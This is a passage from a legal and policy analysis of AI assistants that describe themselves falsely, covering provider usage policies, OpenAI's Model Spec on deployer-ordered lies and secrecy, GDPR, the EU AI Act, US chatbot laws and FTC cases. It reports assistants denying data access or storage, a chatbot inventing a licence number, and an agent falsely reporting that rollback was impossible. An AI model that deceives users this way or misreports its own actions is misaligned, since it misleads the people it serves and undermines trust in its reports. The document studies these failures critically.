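Under OpenAI's more precise rule on credentials, "you" may not state or imply that the AI has them. A deployer that describes its chatbot as "a licensed therapist" clearly breaks this rule. But if the prompt describes the character as unlicensed and the model invents a licence number anyway, as happened on Character.AI, the deployer could say that it neither stated nor implied that the AI had credentials. This is the question of attribution again, but OpenAI, not a court, would be the first to decide it.

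Anthropic's most precise rule requires deployers to tell people that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. A permanent "AI assistant" label above the chat box would probably be enough. In areas such as medicine and law, a stricter rule also requires a qualified person to review the AI's recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. This would rule out an unsupervised Claude-based psychiatrist, even one that described itself honestly. But the grocery assistant could comply with both rules and still falsely tell customers that it doesn't know where they are, because an "AI" label doesn't disclose what data the assistant has about them.

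### "Solely responsible", but to whom

Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, people who build custom GPTs agree that "as between you and OpenAI" they are solely responsible for the GPT's name, instructions and description, and for any output based on them.

The first five words of that clause limit it to dividing responsibility between the builder and OpenAI. It doesn't bind a user, a regulator or a court, none of whom signed it. If a custom GPT tells someone that the chat is confidential, OpenAI can use the clause against the builder, but can't use it to dismiss the user's complaint.

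The words "based on" could also cause disputes. If a builder writes "this chat is private," the same false answer is clearly based on the builder's instructions. But a builder who accurately writes "OpenAI may keep this chat" has a good argument that a denial isn't based on those instructions, because it contradicts them. OpenAI could reply that everything a custom GPT writes is based on its instructions to some extent. On that reading, a hobbyist who made a GPT by filling in a form would accept responsibility for OpenAI's training, which seems a lot to ask.

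OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a separate agreement that business customers sign, incorporated the company's usage policies and any other policies it provides in writing. A grocery chain that breaks the ban on deceit therefore breaks its contract, and OpenAI can act without proving that any customer lost money.

A person who uses Claude directly also has a contract with its maker, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which includes the usage policy. The grocery chain's customers have no such agreement. Anthropic writes that its policy applies to the end users of products that contain Claude, but deployers don't have to reveal that they use Claude. A shopper who doesn't know Anthropic is involved can hardly have agreed to its rules. The shopper also can't easily enforce those rules against the chain, since people generally can't sue over a broken contract between two other parties unless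 the contract was meant to benefit them.

### Personas, secrets and denials

A usage policy prohibits the deployer from writing certain things in a prompt. If the deployer writes them anyway, the result depends on how the provider trained the model.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives deployers a lot of freedom. They can turn the model into a maths tutor or a car salesman. They can also order it to lie, as Fred's developer did to hide the use of GPT-4, but the order must be explicit.

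OpenAI states that only an explicit instruction, not an implied one, can override the honesty rule, and that the rule covers withholding important information as well as false statements. Under the 2025 rules, a model would be wrong to read Snap's line about not mentioning the user's location as permission to lie. The same rules would count the denials in test cases A and C as failures by the model, but would permit the denial in case B if the prompt explicitly ordered it.

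OpenAI illustrates the difference between secrecy and lying with the instruction "Never use the word 'delve'". If a user asks whether the model's instructions contain that word, the model should decline to answer, and a false "no" is a violation. If the user instead asks whether the model is allowed to say the word, and the instruction isn't marked confidential, the model should admit that it isn't, because this question is about what the assistant can do rather than the text of its instructions. A grocery assistant that followed this pattern could refuse to reveal the text in its prompt about location, but would have to answer "Do you know where I am?" truthfully.

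The answer changes if the deployer marks the instruction as strictly confidential. OpenAI then ranks the possible replies from best to worst:

1. a good answer;
2. a refusal;
3. a lie by omission;
4. an outright lie;
5. revealing the confidential information.

In OpenAI's example, a user keeps probing for the secret until the model has to answer yes or no, and the right answer is a false "NO". OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use and to come mostly from people trying to trick the model. That may be true of banned words, but it is much less true of personal data, because ordinary customers have every reason to ask what data an app has about them. A deployer that marks a customer's city as confidential risks having the model treat that customer like an attacker. Even then, "I can't discuss that" is a better reply than a denial.

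OpenAI also wants the model to tell users when an instruction limits its answer. If a deployer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because silently switching units would mislead the user. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is not allowed to discuss location should say so rather than change the subject, unless the deployer has marked the restriction as confidential.

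These rules are stricter in OpenAI's own products. There, the company commits to letting customisation override only its weakest guidelines, and the honesty rule ranks above those. Someone who builds a custom GPT therefore shouldn't be able to make it lie, even though an outside company using the same model through the API can. OpenAI encourages outside companies to follow the stricter principles but doesn't require it. The two parts of the document are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI also treats people who build custom GPTs as developers, who can normally override the honesty default.

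Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the current version, describes the document as giving Claude information about its situation and advice on difficult trade-offs, such as balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information. A deployer's wish to keep its prompt secret creates such a trade-off, but wanting customers to believe something false about their own data is harder to describe as protecting sensitive information.

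### An assistant told to say it stores nothing

Suppose the grocery chain keeps every chat for a year and adds this line to its prompt: "If customers ask, tell them we don't store their chats."

If the chain, as deployer, knows about the year-long storage, the line breaks OpenAI's ban on deceit. It probably also breaks Anthropic's ban on techniques that distort behaviour by impairing decisions, since a false reassurance can change what a customer chooses to reveal. Neither the "AI assistant" label nor an accurate privacy notice makes the line acceptable. Even if the chain deleted the stored chats, the line might still be false, because the provider may keep its own logs.

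Whether the model complies with the *Model Spec* depends on what else is in its input. If the prompt contains only the false line, the input gives no reason to doubt it, because many honest deployers could write the same sentence. A model that repeats the line is then complying, as in case D.

Now suppose the prompt also includes the line "Chats are kept for 12 months for marketing analysis", which shows that the answer the model has been told to give is false. Under the 2025 rules, the model should probably give that answer anyway. Fred's developer gave a similar order, and OpenAI comments that the model should comply "without trying to police the truth". The best argument against this reading is that deployers can't override OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, and lying to customers about their data may well be illegal. But the model would have to infer the illegality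 from a couple of sentences, without being told which country's law applies or what else the chain has told its customers.

OpenAI forbids deployers to instruct the model to describe itself falsely, but trains the model to follow such an instruction. One reasonable argument for this arrangement is that a model that refused every instruction it found suspicious would also refuse to play characters, run security tests or keep trade secrets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the use of a few fixed rules and a larger number of defaults as a way to give users and developers as much freedom and control as safety allows.

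OpenAI also relies on competition to keep developers from imposing overly restrictive rules on their users. This works when users can see the restriction, because people who get tired of an assistant that only discusses recipes can find another one. But a customer who is falsely told "we don't store your chats" sees no reason to leave, and may even prefer this assistant to a competitor's that admits to storing them.

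For this reason I think statements about users' data deserve an exception. When the model's input shows that a reassurance about storage or data access is false, the model should decline to give it, whatever the deployer has ordered. The rule would barely affect honest deployers, who have no reason to put the true retention period in a prompt and then order the model to deny it. Dishonest deployers could get around the rule by leaving the true period out, but then the model at least wouldn't be giving a reassurance that its input contradicts. The rule would still protect customers from careless prompts in which one team stated the true period and another told the model to deny it.

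OpenAI may have moved in this direction. When it added the section on capabilities and limits in August 2026, it also clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with leading questions such as "You don't keep this, do you?"

A written rule is only useful if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from published behaviour specifications, using automatically generated prompts and other models as judges. It found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees when it was supposed to be rationally optimistic. OpenAI has since built its own test suite to measure how well models follow the *Model Spec* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). A deployer that relies on the honesty default should still test that default with its own prompt.

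### Who bears the loss

Usage policies don't replace the law, and providers say so. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements", and Anthropic tells deployers to follow local law where it is stricter. A provider and deployer that fully comply with the provider's policy can still lose a deception case.

After the chain loses, it will look for a clause that lets it recover the money. One such clause is a warranty, a promise that something is true or will work in a certain way. In case D, a warranty that the documentation accurately describes where personal data goes would be very useful. In case C, the chain would need a warranty that the model follows instructions reliably, which is much harder to get. In case B, the chain itself broke the provider's rules, so it can hardly expect the provider to pay.

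Providers can limit these promises with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model's output may be inaccurate. This protects a provider against a business more than a similar warning protects the business against its customers, because the chain's lawyers could read the contract before signing it, while a shopper sees one line of small print under a chat box. The disclaimer covers a model that ignores its prompt, but it doesn't obviously cover a web page on which the provider's own staff misstated where the city goes.

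An indemnity can shift the loss to either the provider or the chain, so the chain has to check which claims are covered. An indemnity that covers only copyright claims won't cover a claim over a false denial. If the chain has promised to cover claims arising from its app, it may have to pay the provider's legal costs when a customer sues both companies.

The contract may also cap what either side can recover. Suppose case D costs the chain £200,000 in refunds and legal fees, and the chain paid the provider £30,000 over the previous year. If the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, the chain loses at least £170,000, even if it proves that the documentation was wrong. A large retailer might negotiate a higher cap, but a small shop that accepted the standard terms online probably can't.

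Deployers therefore often bear the loss even when the provider caused most of the problem. A chain with some bargaining power would do well to ask for accurate documentation of every data flow, advance notice of changes, and an indemnity for false statements that come from the provider's documents.

### How a provider could enforce its rules

Until October 2022, developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications in advance, according to the policy's change log, and that November OpenAI also stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would instead use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Since November 2026, services that give others direct access to its models have needed prior approval. A company that merely builds a model into its app does not need it, so OpenAI doesn't have to review the grocery chain's prompt before customers start using the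 app.

Monitoring is poorly suited to detecting false self-descriptions. The provider can see "we don't store your chats" in a deployer's prompt but can't see what the deployer stores, so it can't tell an honest deployer from a dishonest one. It can detect the violation only if the prompt also contains the truth or someone complains. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate output by email, but a customer who doesn't know that the assistant runs on Claude won't know to write to Anthropic. Because providers let deployers keep the model's name secret, they miss reports from some of the people best placed to make them.

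Neither usage policy names a deployer that the company has sanctioned over a false self-description or gives figures for how often it has acted on one, so readers can't tell from these documents how strictly either company applies its rules. The sanctions would do little for people who had already received a false answer. Cutting off the chain's access would stop the assistant, but it wouldn't delete a year of stored chats or tell customers that those chats exist.

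### When a policy becomes a promise to the public

Providers publish these documents on the open web. A provider that misdescribes its own conduct in them could be making a representation to consumers, as it would in an advertisement.

Much depends on the policy's wording. When Anthropic writes that consumer-facing chatbots "must disclose" that they are AI, it is giving deployers a rule, and a reasonable reader wouldn't take that as a guarantee that every deployer complies. But Anthropic also writes that its safeguards team uses detection and monitoring to enforce the policy, and OpenAI writes "We monitor and enforce policies". These are factual claims about what the companies do. One missed violation wouldn't make them false, since no monitoring catches everything. But if a provider routinely ignored detailed reports about deceptive prompts, a regulator could argue that its claim to enforce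 the rules was misleading. The Consumer Federation made a similar argument about Character.AI and Meta.

In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to uphold a principle of safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI "across all deployments of our models", which would include the grocery chain's app. It also says that "Users can always access a transparent experience" through its own products. Someone could reasonably ask how the privacy promise fits with a model that obeys an order to lie about storage.

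OpenAI would probably argue that the document describes a goal, which Guo and Wolfe call a "north star". That defence is strong when a model occasionally fails to do what OpenAI intended, but weaker when it works as designed, as it would if it obeyed an explicit order to deny storing chats.

A regulator would also have to show that the promise was material, and few shoppers read a model specification before using a shop's assistant. Business customers are more likely to have relied on one, because they compare providers' policies before choosing a model. A regulator would have an easier case if the company had made a specific promise to ordinary users. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT "will continue to tell users which model is active when asked", while it was sending some sensitive conversations to a model the user had not selected. If ChatGPT then named the wrong model, the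 user would have received both a false self-description and the company's written assurance that the answer could be trusted.

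## Duties to inform users under European law and US chatbot statutes

A company decides what to promise in a usage policy, but several laws require it to tell users certain things. Suppose the grocery chain also has shops in France, and a customer in Lyon asks the assistant, "Do you know where I am?" The app has sent the model the customer's city, but the assistant replies that it has no access to their location.

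### Who has to explain the data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides how to use personal data, from the processors that handle it on the controller's behalf. The grocery chain is normally the controller, because it chose to offer the assistant and to send the city with each question. The model provider is its processor as long as it uses the data only to supply the service the chain ordered. Under the UK's version of the law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) likewise classified Snap as the controller and OpenAI as its processor.

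A company can be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another. If the provider trains its next model on the chats for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it. Logs that a provider keeps to detect abuse are harder to classify, because the provider designed the monitoring and benefits from it but has usually written it into the contract as part of the service.

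The controller has the duty to inform. When it collects data from someone, Article 13 requires it to tell that person, among other things:

- who it is;
- why it wants the data and on what legal basis;
- who will receive the data, by name or by category;
- whether it will send the data outside the EU;
- how long it will keep the data, or how it decides this.

Processors count as recipients, so the chain can't leave the model provider out of its privacy notice just because the provider works for it. The text of Article 13 lets the chain give a category, such as "AI service providers", instead of the provider's name. But in *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who formally asks a company for their data is entitled to know the actual recipients, unless the company can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

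### Whether a false answer undoes a correct notice

If the notice correctly states that the assistant receives the customer's city, the chain could argue that it complied with Article 13. The information was available when the app collected the data, even if a later chat contained a mistake.

The argument is fairly strong under Article 13 but weaker under Article 5, which requires companies to process personal data fairly and transparently, not just publish a notice. Someone who reads the notice and then gets the opposite answer from the same company can't know which to believe. The chain must also be able to show that it complies, so a regulator could ask how it tested the assistant's answers about personal data. No EU court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's false answer breaks these rules.

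The customer's question might also count as a legal request for access to their data. Under Article 15, people can ask a controller whether it is processing data about them, and the request doesn't have to take any particular form. The chain could reasonably argue that a casual question to a shopping assistant isn't such a request. That would be harder to argue if a customer typed "What data do you hold about me?" into a chat that the chain advertises as the place for account questions.

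A regulator can order the chain to correct the assistant even if nobody was at fault. It can fine the chain only if the chain was at least negligent, as the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). Fines for breaching these transparency rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The chain would be most exposed to a fine in test case B if its own staff had written the concealing instruction. In case A it was probably negligent if it never asked the assistant the obvious question. In cases C and D it has a decent defence until complaints arrive. Italy's data protection authority has already penalised a chatbot company, partly for what the company told users about their data.

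Customers can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, which gives them a better chance than a negligence claim like Moffatt's. They still have to prove some damage, because the Court of Justice has ruled that a breach alone isn't enough.

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

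### Two kinds of provider in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "provider" to include more than companies that train models. Under the definitions quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

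The grocery chain is therefore usually both a deployer and a provider, because it uses the assistant and has also built it around another company's model and put its own name on it. The Act calls a company that builds on a model in this way a "downstream provider", a term that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists among its definitions. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the term applies whether the model is the company's own or someone else's. Here, "model maker" means the company behind the model, and "system provider" means the company that offers the finished assistant.

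If the chain buys a finished chatbot instead, the seller is normally the system provider and the chain is only a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this holds even when a business integrates the chatbot into its own processes, provided the business doesn't need to modify the chatbot. A company that modifies an existing system, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. It is less clear whether writing a system prompt, a much lighter change than retraining, would be enough.

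The Act has no separate role for the prompt author. Employees who follow a company's instructions aren't deployers, and the company remains the deployer if contractors help run the system under its control. A hobbyist who writes a character purely for fun probably has no duties as a deployer, but one who regularly earns money from it may have some.

Article 25 can also turn a company into the provider of another company's system, but only if the system is high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* covers a company that:

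- puts its name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies one; or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An ordinary shopping assistant isn't high-risk. If the chain used it to screen job applicants, it probably would be, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The original system provider would then have to inform the chain of "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A provider that knew its assistant tended to ignore instructions about location would have to tell a business using it for recruitment, but Article 25 doesn't require it to tell a business using it only to help shoppers.

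CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Instructing the model to deny having a customer's location wouldn't change it that much.

### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these rules in July 2026.

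| Part of the AI Act | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful deception | Has applied since February 2025 |
| Article 53 | What model makers must tell system providers | Has applied since August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 |
| Article 50(1) | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Has applied since 2 August 2026 |
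| Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Applies to new systems since 2 August and to older ones since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 25 | Becoming the provider of a high-risk system | Will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system |

So the rebranding rule doesn't apply to anyone yet, but the duty to reveal that a chatbot is AI applies to both old and new chatbots.

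### What model makers must tell system providers

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model makers to give companies that intend to build on a model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations", and to keep that information up to date. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, usage policies, maximum input size and, where relevant, how it interacts with outside software.

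The list doesn't specifically include how reliably a model describes its own data access. The general duty to explain limitations could still cover this, especially if the model maker has measured the problem. A false denial of data access that recurs across many products is an unusually important omission, even though no document can list everything a general-purpose model gets wrong.

Article 53 may be most useful in test case D, where the documentation wrongly says that a location feature sends the city only to a search tool. The chain could argue that this misdescribes how the model interacts with outside software. The model maker might reply that the feature is part of its API, not the model, so the article doesn't cover it.

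The chain can at least take the dispute to a regulator. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets system providers report suspected breaches by model makers. The Commission can fine a model maker, but the chain would still need a contract claim to recover its losses.

The documentation duty doesn't cover free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A chain that builds its assistant on an exempt model may have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

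### An honest AI label and a false denial

Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, system providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In the grocery example, this duty falls on the chain if it built the assistant, or on the seller if the chain bought it ready-made. The model maker does not have this duty when another company builds an assistant on its model, but the Commission encourages the model maker to help.

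The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange sufficient in most cases, but expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a vague label like "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks about its nature, and an AI agent that deals with other people must reveal whom it is acting for.

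As with Anthropic's labelling rule, the assistant could comply with all of these duties by saying, "I'm an AI assistant, and I have no access to your location." The required notice concerns the "artificial, non-human nature" of what the customer is talking to, not the data it receives. Some customers might trust the denial more because the assistant has just disclosed that it is a machine.

Providers and deployers can't use the AI label as a defence under other laws. Article 50 of the AI Act leaves other transparency duties in place, and the Commission notes that the information required by data protection law serves a different purpose. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

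The AI Act arguably prohibits some false denials. Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour, and an instruction to conceal the customer's location looks purposeful. However, the ban applies only if the practice also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. That condition would exclude most denials by a grocery assistant, but perhaps not one by a messaging app whose user is hiding from a violent former partner.

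The authority that enforces Article 50 depends partly on who made the model. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities handle most cases and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the model and the system, as with ChatGPT, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. My AI would fall under the second rule because the EU has designated Snapchat as such a platform. The grocery chain would normally answer to a national authority.

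### The EU rule on misleading traders

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the denial more closely because it concerns whether a business misleads its customers. It prohibits giving consumers false information about matters such as a product's main characteristics, if this is likely to cause the average consumer to take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. National laws implement the directive, and the Hamm court applied Germany's version to the clinic whose chatbot invented specialist titles.

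Under EU law, a single false answer to one consumer can be a misleading commercial practice. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a departing subscriber the wrong end date for the period he had already paid for. The company argued that this was an isolated mistake. The Court of Justice held that it was still misleading, even though it was unintentional, affected one customer, and concerned something he could have found out for himself.

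The grocery chain would be unlikely to do better by arguing that its denial was rare or that the privacy notice was correct. The Hungarian case involved a human employee, but the reasoning concerned the information the customer received, and a customer who asks a company's chatbot is in much the same position. The false answer would be enough in all four test cases, including C and D, where the chain did little or nothing wrong.

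The chain's best defence is that the denial didn't affect a transactional decision. But the Court of Justice has held that the term includes a decision to enter a shop, and Commission guidance applies it to choices such as whether to continue using an online service. So a customer who keeps using the app because they think it doesn't know their city could be making a transactional decision. A customer who asked out of curiosity after they had finished shopping probably wouldn't be, although the test concerns the average consumer, not that particular person.

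A duty to inform users is easier to establish when the company sells the assistant itself. The European Commission notes that traders must explain a service's main characteristics before a consumer is bound by a contract, and that for a paid chatbot or companion app these may include its AI functions. By the same logic, what a companion app records about its users might well count as a main characteristic.

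The directive applies to businesses dealing with consumers, so it is hard to use against a model maker that has only given false documentation to other businesses in the supply chain. Authorities and consumer associations can seek an order to stop an unfair practice. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract.

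### Damage that product liability covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and the supplier of a defective component can be liable along with the company that sells the finished product. Injured people don't have to prove negligence. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones remain under the 1985 directive.

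Most false self-descriptions don't cause the kinds of damage these rules cover, though the rules otherwise seem well suited to a wrapped assistant. People can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Under the directive's recitals, purely economic loss and privacy infringements don't by themselves create liability, so the customer in Lyon would have no claim.

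Other false self-descriptions could qualify. Suppose an assistant in a photo app falsely reports that it has backed up a user's family pictures, and the user deletes the originals. The lost data has no professional use, so the user could argue that the assistant was defective and caused the loss. The company might respond that the user deleted the pictures. Jason Lemkin couldn't have used this rule if Replit's false statement about rollback had cost him a business database.

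A claim against the model maker would also require proof that its model was defective and made the whole assistant defective. This would be harder to prove in case B, where the model followed an instruction, than in case A, where its default behavior was to deny having the data.

### US laws on companions and claimed credentials

US states have mostly written chatbot laws about more specific risks, such as emotional dependence on AI companions or chatbots that pose as doctors.

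| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law | California's AB 489 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Operators who make companion chatbots available in the state | Operators who provide AI companions | Those who develop or deploy an AI system that uses protected healthcare terms |
| What the law requires about self-description | The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, with extra reminders for known minors | The operator must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start and at least every three hours | The system must not imply that a licensed human professional is providing its care or advice |
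| Who may act | Anyone who suffers an injury in fact because of a violation | The attorney general | The relevant health licensing boards and enforcement agencies |

SB 243 and New York's law also require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both make exceptions for customer-service bots, so the grocery assistant would normally fall outside them. My AI is more likely to be covered, since Snap told it to act as a friend and people can talk to it over many sessions. If the laws cover it, Snap would have to comply as the operator. OpenAI wouldn't become an operator merely by supplying the model, although it might be one for ChatGPT if people can use ChatGPT as a companion.

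As with Article 50, neither law would make My AI's location denial a violation. SB 243 lets an injured user claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, so they would not have to prove a financial loss, but they must first show that the operator broke one of the law's rules.

Maine has a broader rule that covers ordinary shopping. A business there may not use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. The grocery chain would have to comply, but again it would only have to disclose that the assistant is AI.

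AB 489 goes further because it regulates a claim a chatbot may make about itself. It covers a system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a false credential that the model invents during a conversation can break the law even if nobody wrote it in a prompt. That would have helped the testers whose Character.AI character claimed a licence although its description called it unlicensed. The law may also reach more than one company, since it covers anyone who "develops or deploys" the system. A model maker could object that it developed only the model, not the therapist service that made the claim.

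These laws do not cover confidentiality or location. A companion chatbot could repeatedly disclose that it is an AI, claim no professional licence, and still tell a user that "this stays between us" while its operator stores every message. A user in California or New York who objected to that statement would have to rely on privacy law or general consumer-protection law.

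## What regulators have penalised so far

Users and regulators have to rely on general consumer-protection law when no chatbot statute covers a false statement about data. Regulators have repeatedly used that law against sellers of AI products since 2024. In all the completed actions described here, they objected to something people had written, said or left out, usually in marketing. None of them penalised a company for a sentence its assistant generated about itself.

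### The cases and who made the claims

On 25 September 2024, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. Davis Polk's *FTC announces new enforcement initiative targeting deceptive AI practices* (2024) describes the agency's concerns that companies were using hype about AI to lure people into bogus schemes, and that some were selling AI tools that others could use to deceive. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the five companies as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr. DoNotPay's case is the most relevant to self-descriptions because the company sold a chatbot that supposedly did a lawyer's work.

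The table covers DoNotPay, later FTC cases, and actions by Texas, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Italy's competition authority. The third column contains allegations, not court findings.

| Company | Claim or omission | What the authority alleged | Parties charged, and any supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" worked like a human lawyer | It had not tested this, and some advertised features were unavailable | DoNotPay. The FTC mentioned OpenAI's technology but did not charge OpenAI | $193,000, notices to subscribers, and evidence for future claims (January 2025) |
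| Evolv | Its AI scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons and flagged laptops and binders | Evolv | Some schools could cancel their contracts (settled November 2024) |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It did not do so for all websites | Two accessiBe companies | $1 million, and evidence for future claims (April 2025) |
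| Workado | Its detector recognised AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy | Accuracy on non-academic text was 53.2% | Workado, but not the students who built the model | Evidence for future claims, and notices to customers (August 2025) |
| Growth Cave | Its AI software automated nearly all the work of running an online course | Users still had to do some of the work by hand | Growth Cave, related companies and executives | $48.6 million judgment, partly suspended (early 2026) |
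| Air AI | Its conversational AI could replace service staff, and buyers would earn substantial sums | Buyers did not earn the promised profits | Air AI, five related companies and three owners | $18 million judgment, with $50,000 to pay (March 2026) |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | AI picked out buyers from conversations near their devices, with their consent | The service used no voice data, and nobody had consented | All three, including the firm that supplied the service to Cox | $930,000 in total (August 2026) |
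| Pieces Technologies | Its clinical AI had a very low rate of severe errors | The advertised figures were probably inaccurate | Pieces | Duties to explain its figures, with no fine (Texas, September 2024) |
| Presto Automation | It presented its drive-through voice AI as its own, and later as needing no human order-takers | Another company's AI ran the early units, and later most orders needed human help | Presto, but not its supplier | Order to stop violations, with no fine (SEC, January 2025) |
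| DeepSeek | It gave no sufficiently clear warning that its chatbot could invent things | Users might not realise how unreliable the answers were | DeepSeek | Binding commitments, with no fine (Italy) |

Several of these products aren't chatbots, but the disputes are similar. Evolv's customers bought its scanners based on what the company said they could detect. The FTC alleged that one scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, half of its alarms were false. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes the FTC's allegation that the scanners detected only metal, although Evolv had insisted they were not metal detectors.

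The supply chain for Workado's product resembled that of a wrapped assistant. According to the FTC, the company didn't build, train or fine-tune the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had trained it on academic text for an undergraduate thesis and published it as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". Workado then advertised the detector for much more than academic writing. The FTC charged only Workado, which had ignored the limits the students put in the model's name. A provider that warns deployers about its model's false denials would have a similar argument against a deployer that calls its assistant completely reliable.

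The Presto case concerned whose AI was in the product. Until September 2022, all the voice units Presto had installed at drive-through restaurants used another company's speech recognition, and Presto failed to disclose this. It later introduced its own version and claimed that this removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with most orders. The Presto case is the closest completed case to an assistant that names the wrong maker, but the SEC acted to protect investors, who have more reason than a grocery shopper to care who owns the technology.

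Texas settled with Pieces, which sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state attorney general thought was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures if it advertises them. An assistant that tells a nurse "I almost never make serious mistakes" would be repeating the same claim, though Texas challenged only what the company had published.

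Italy's competition authority opened proceedings against DeepSeek in June 2025 for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. DeepSeek's chatbot is a first-party assistant, but the authority also appears to have closed a similar case against the company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives people access to other companies' chatbots. That would be the closest Italian case to a wrapped assistant, and it would suggest that an app has to warn its own users about errors in models it didn't train.

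### DoNotPay and the lawyer that nobody tested

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for help with consumer and legal problems. It advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" letters demanding payment. The FTC described a much simpler service in its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot then asked for any other questions or concerns, and gave the same irrelevant reply about updating their profile whatever the person typed. The resulting half-page letter contained the phrase, a sum of money and a warning that failing to settle could be expensive.

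The FTC alleged that some of DoNotPay's claims were false, including that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. The company's main claim was that its service worked like a human lawyer. The FTC could more easily show that this claim was "not substantiated", meaning that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made it, than work out how often the service's letters were wrong. Employees hadn't tested most of the legal features for quality and accuracy, and the company hadn't hired lawyers to do so.

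This theory could be useful against a deployer that advertises its assistant's honesty. If the grocery chain tells customers "Ask our assistant what we know about you" without ever checking the answers, a regulator could argue that the chain had no basis for implying they were accurate. The regulator might not have to prove how often the assistant denies having the customer's city.

In its case against DoNotPay, the FTC mentioned OpenAI in one sentence, which listed a connection to ChatGPT among the technologies behind the service. The FTC added that none of these technologies had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law. It held that limitation against DoNotPay, which had promised a lawyer's expertise, and didn't accuse OpenAI of anything.

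The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay includes a chatbot's statements about itself. DoNotPay's website showed screenshots of conversations in which the chatbot offered its services, including one where it said, "I can file court filing forms for you." The FTC attached these pages as exhibits and treated their contents as part of the company's advertising. One set of screenshots promoted letters to people who had defamed the subscriber, a feature the FTC says was sometimes unavailable while the website was advertising it.

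The FTC did not have to argue that a chatbot's words count as its deployer's, because DoNotPay had chosen to publish these words. They also look scripted rather than composed by a model. The exhibits show that a company can adopt its assistant's self-description by putting it in an advertisement, but they do not settle what happens when only one subscriber sees it.

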